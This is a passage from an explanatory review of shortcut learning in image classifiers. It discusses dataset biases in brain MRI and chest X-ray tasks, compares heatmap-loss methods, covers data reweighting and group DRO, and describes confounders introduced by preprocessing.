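This second explanation is plausible because the dataset has a known fault, which Akter and colleagues mention, citing *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* (Wallis and Buvat, 2022). Wallis and Buvat classified the tumour types with high accuracy without giving the classifier any information about the tumour. They attribute this to how radiologists chose which slices of each whole-head MRI scan to include in the dataset. Pituitary tumours, for instance, grow at the base of the brain,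 so the surrounding anatomy can reveal that a slice comes from there even if the tumour is hidden.

Wallis and Buvat reported that no other paper using the dataset had mentioned the bias. Because of this bias, 94% accuracy is not evidence that a network used the tumour. The bias doesn't prove that Akter and colleagues' networks made no use of it, but covering the tumours in their test slices would help to show whether they did.

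### Whether better maps bring better generalisation

If a heatmap loss really changes the evidence, the network should do better on images where the old cue no longer helps. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this with training images that came with a marked region of interest. They compared several methods, including these three:

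- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores at pixels outside the region.
- ActDiff also runs a copy of the image with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalises any difference between the features the network computes for the two versions.
- Masked training uses only the shuffled copies and has no penalty.

GradMask penalizes pixel gradients, so a network can't meet its objective just by moving features within the last grid. But the gradient can be zero at a pixel the network uses, for example when two cues are present and either one is enough for the prediction.

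On artificial images, most methods that improved generalisation also improved the maps. The task was to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In training, the position of a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer, but in the test images each position had the opposite meaning. The ordinary network learned to use the box and got an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross test images the wrong way round. GradMask and ActDiff moved the heat in the maps away from the box and improved the results. Masked training also solved the task, but its maps still highlighted the box.

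Viviano and colleagues then built two X-ray tasks with a similar reversal. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the positive training images came from one collection, and 90% of the positive test images from the other. For pneumonia, the cue was whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the IoU between a map of pixel gradients and the region of interest.

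| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For hearts, GradMask and ActDiff improved the maps considerably and the AUC slightly. Masked training had the highest AUC, but its maps were no better than the ordinary network's. For pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but an AUC no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUC, but its maps overlapped the region slightly less than the ordinary network's.

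Viviano and colleagues conclude that a badly placed map is an unreliable sign of poor generalisation, and that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. Beam direction, for example, changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a penalty on everything outside the lungs can't remove its effect.

They acknowledge that their training sets were small and the reversals severe. None of their penalties acted on class activation maps, so the results apply more to heatmap losses in general than to Singh and colleagues' method. In addition, overlap measures only localisation.

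Removing harmless context can worsen performance. When neither the collection nor the beam direction predicted the disease, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. GradMask left both AUCs nearly unchanged.

### Changing the training images

Masked training is one of a different group of remedies, which weaken the link between the cue and the label in the training data. The network can't get around this by moving features, because a cue that no longer predicts the label doesn't help lower the classification loss, wherever the network represents it. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds in 2020, and it became much less sensitive to the background. Training on the balanced photographs of doctors and nurses similarly reduced reliance on gender.

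In the COCO-Stuff experiments, weighting images of an object without its companion ten times as heavily, or removing images that show both, raised precision on images without the companion more than a heatmap loss did. In the repeated experiment, both methods lowered precision on images with the companion by about five points. Removal also discards 29,332 of the 82,783 training images. Singh and colleagues reported that removal lowered that precision much further, to 28.7, but the repeated experiment did not reproduce this.

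Their own preferred method splits the 2,048 channels before the final weighted sum into two halves. When an object appears without its companion, training replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the weights of the first half. The first half must therefore learn to recognise the object alone, while both halves can use context in all other images. The network kept nearly all of its precision on images that show the object with its companion.

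The method also gives extra weight to the rare images without the companion. When Kim and colleagues left out this weighting, precision without the companion fell from 28.1 to 23.6, slightly below ordinary training. They also found that simple weighting did much better than splitting on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. With weighting, the network ranked 29.5% of attributes without their usual companion in its top three, compared with 12.2% with splitting.

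### Training for the worst group

Developers can also change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, a method from 2019, sorts the training images into groups by label and cue, and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. The invented train photographs form four groups: 95 trains with rails, 5 trains without rails, 5 images of rails without a train, and 895 images with neither. If none of the 100 other images with a metal panel shows rails, three simple rules compare as follows.

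| Rule for answering "train" | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Rails are present | 99% | 0% |
| Rails and a panel are present | 99.5% | 0% |
| A panel is present | 90% | 89% |

Ordinary training favours one of the first two rules, both of which misclassify every train without rails. The worst-group objective favours the rule based on the panel, although it makes many more mistakes on images like those in the training set. A developer who expects the camera to be used on trains on a factory floor might accept the extra mistakes.

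The method needs a label for the cue in every training image, so someone must already know that rails are a problem. A heatmap can help people find a cue to label. Small groups are another weakness, since a large network could memorise the five trains without rails and learn little about trains in general. Ordinary performance also still drops in newer models, as Yang and colleagues' 2025 results show.

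### Removing the cue before training

Sometimes developers can remove a known cue from the images. *An unexpected confounder* found that classifiers of brain scans from different databases used the shape of the brain even when it had no clinical relevance. Standard preparation shifts, scales and tilts each scan to match the others, which leaves differences in shape. The paper proposes also warping the scans so that the outlines of the brains match, which removed the effect.

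Preparing an image can also introduce a cue. Before training a network to detect Alzheimer's disease, researchers often use software to remove the skull from the scan, leaving only the brain. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports that this step improved accuracy but led the network to rely on brain volume. Volume is a well-established sign of the disease, so the network's evidence was medically relevant, but it came largely from how the software had prepared the image. A loss that kept the heat inside the brain would not have prevented this, because the evidence already lay there.
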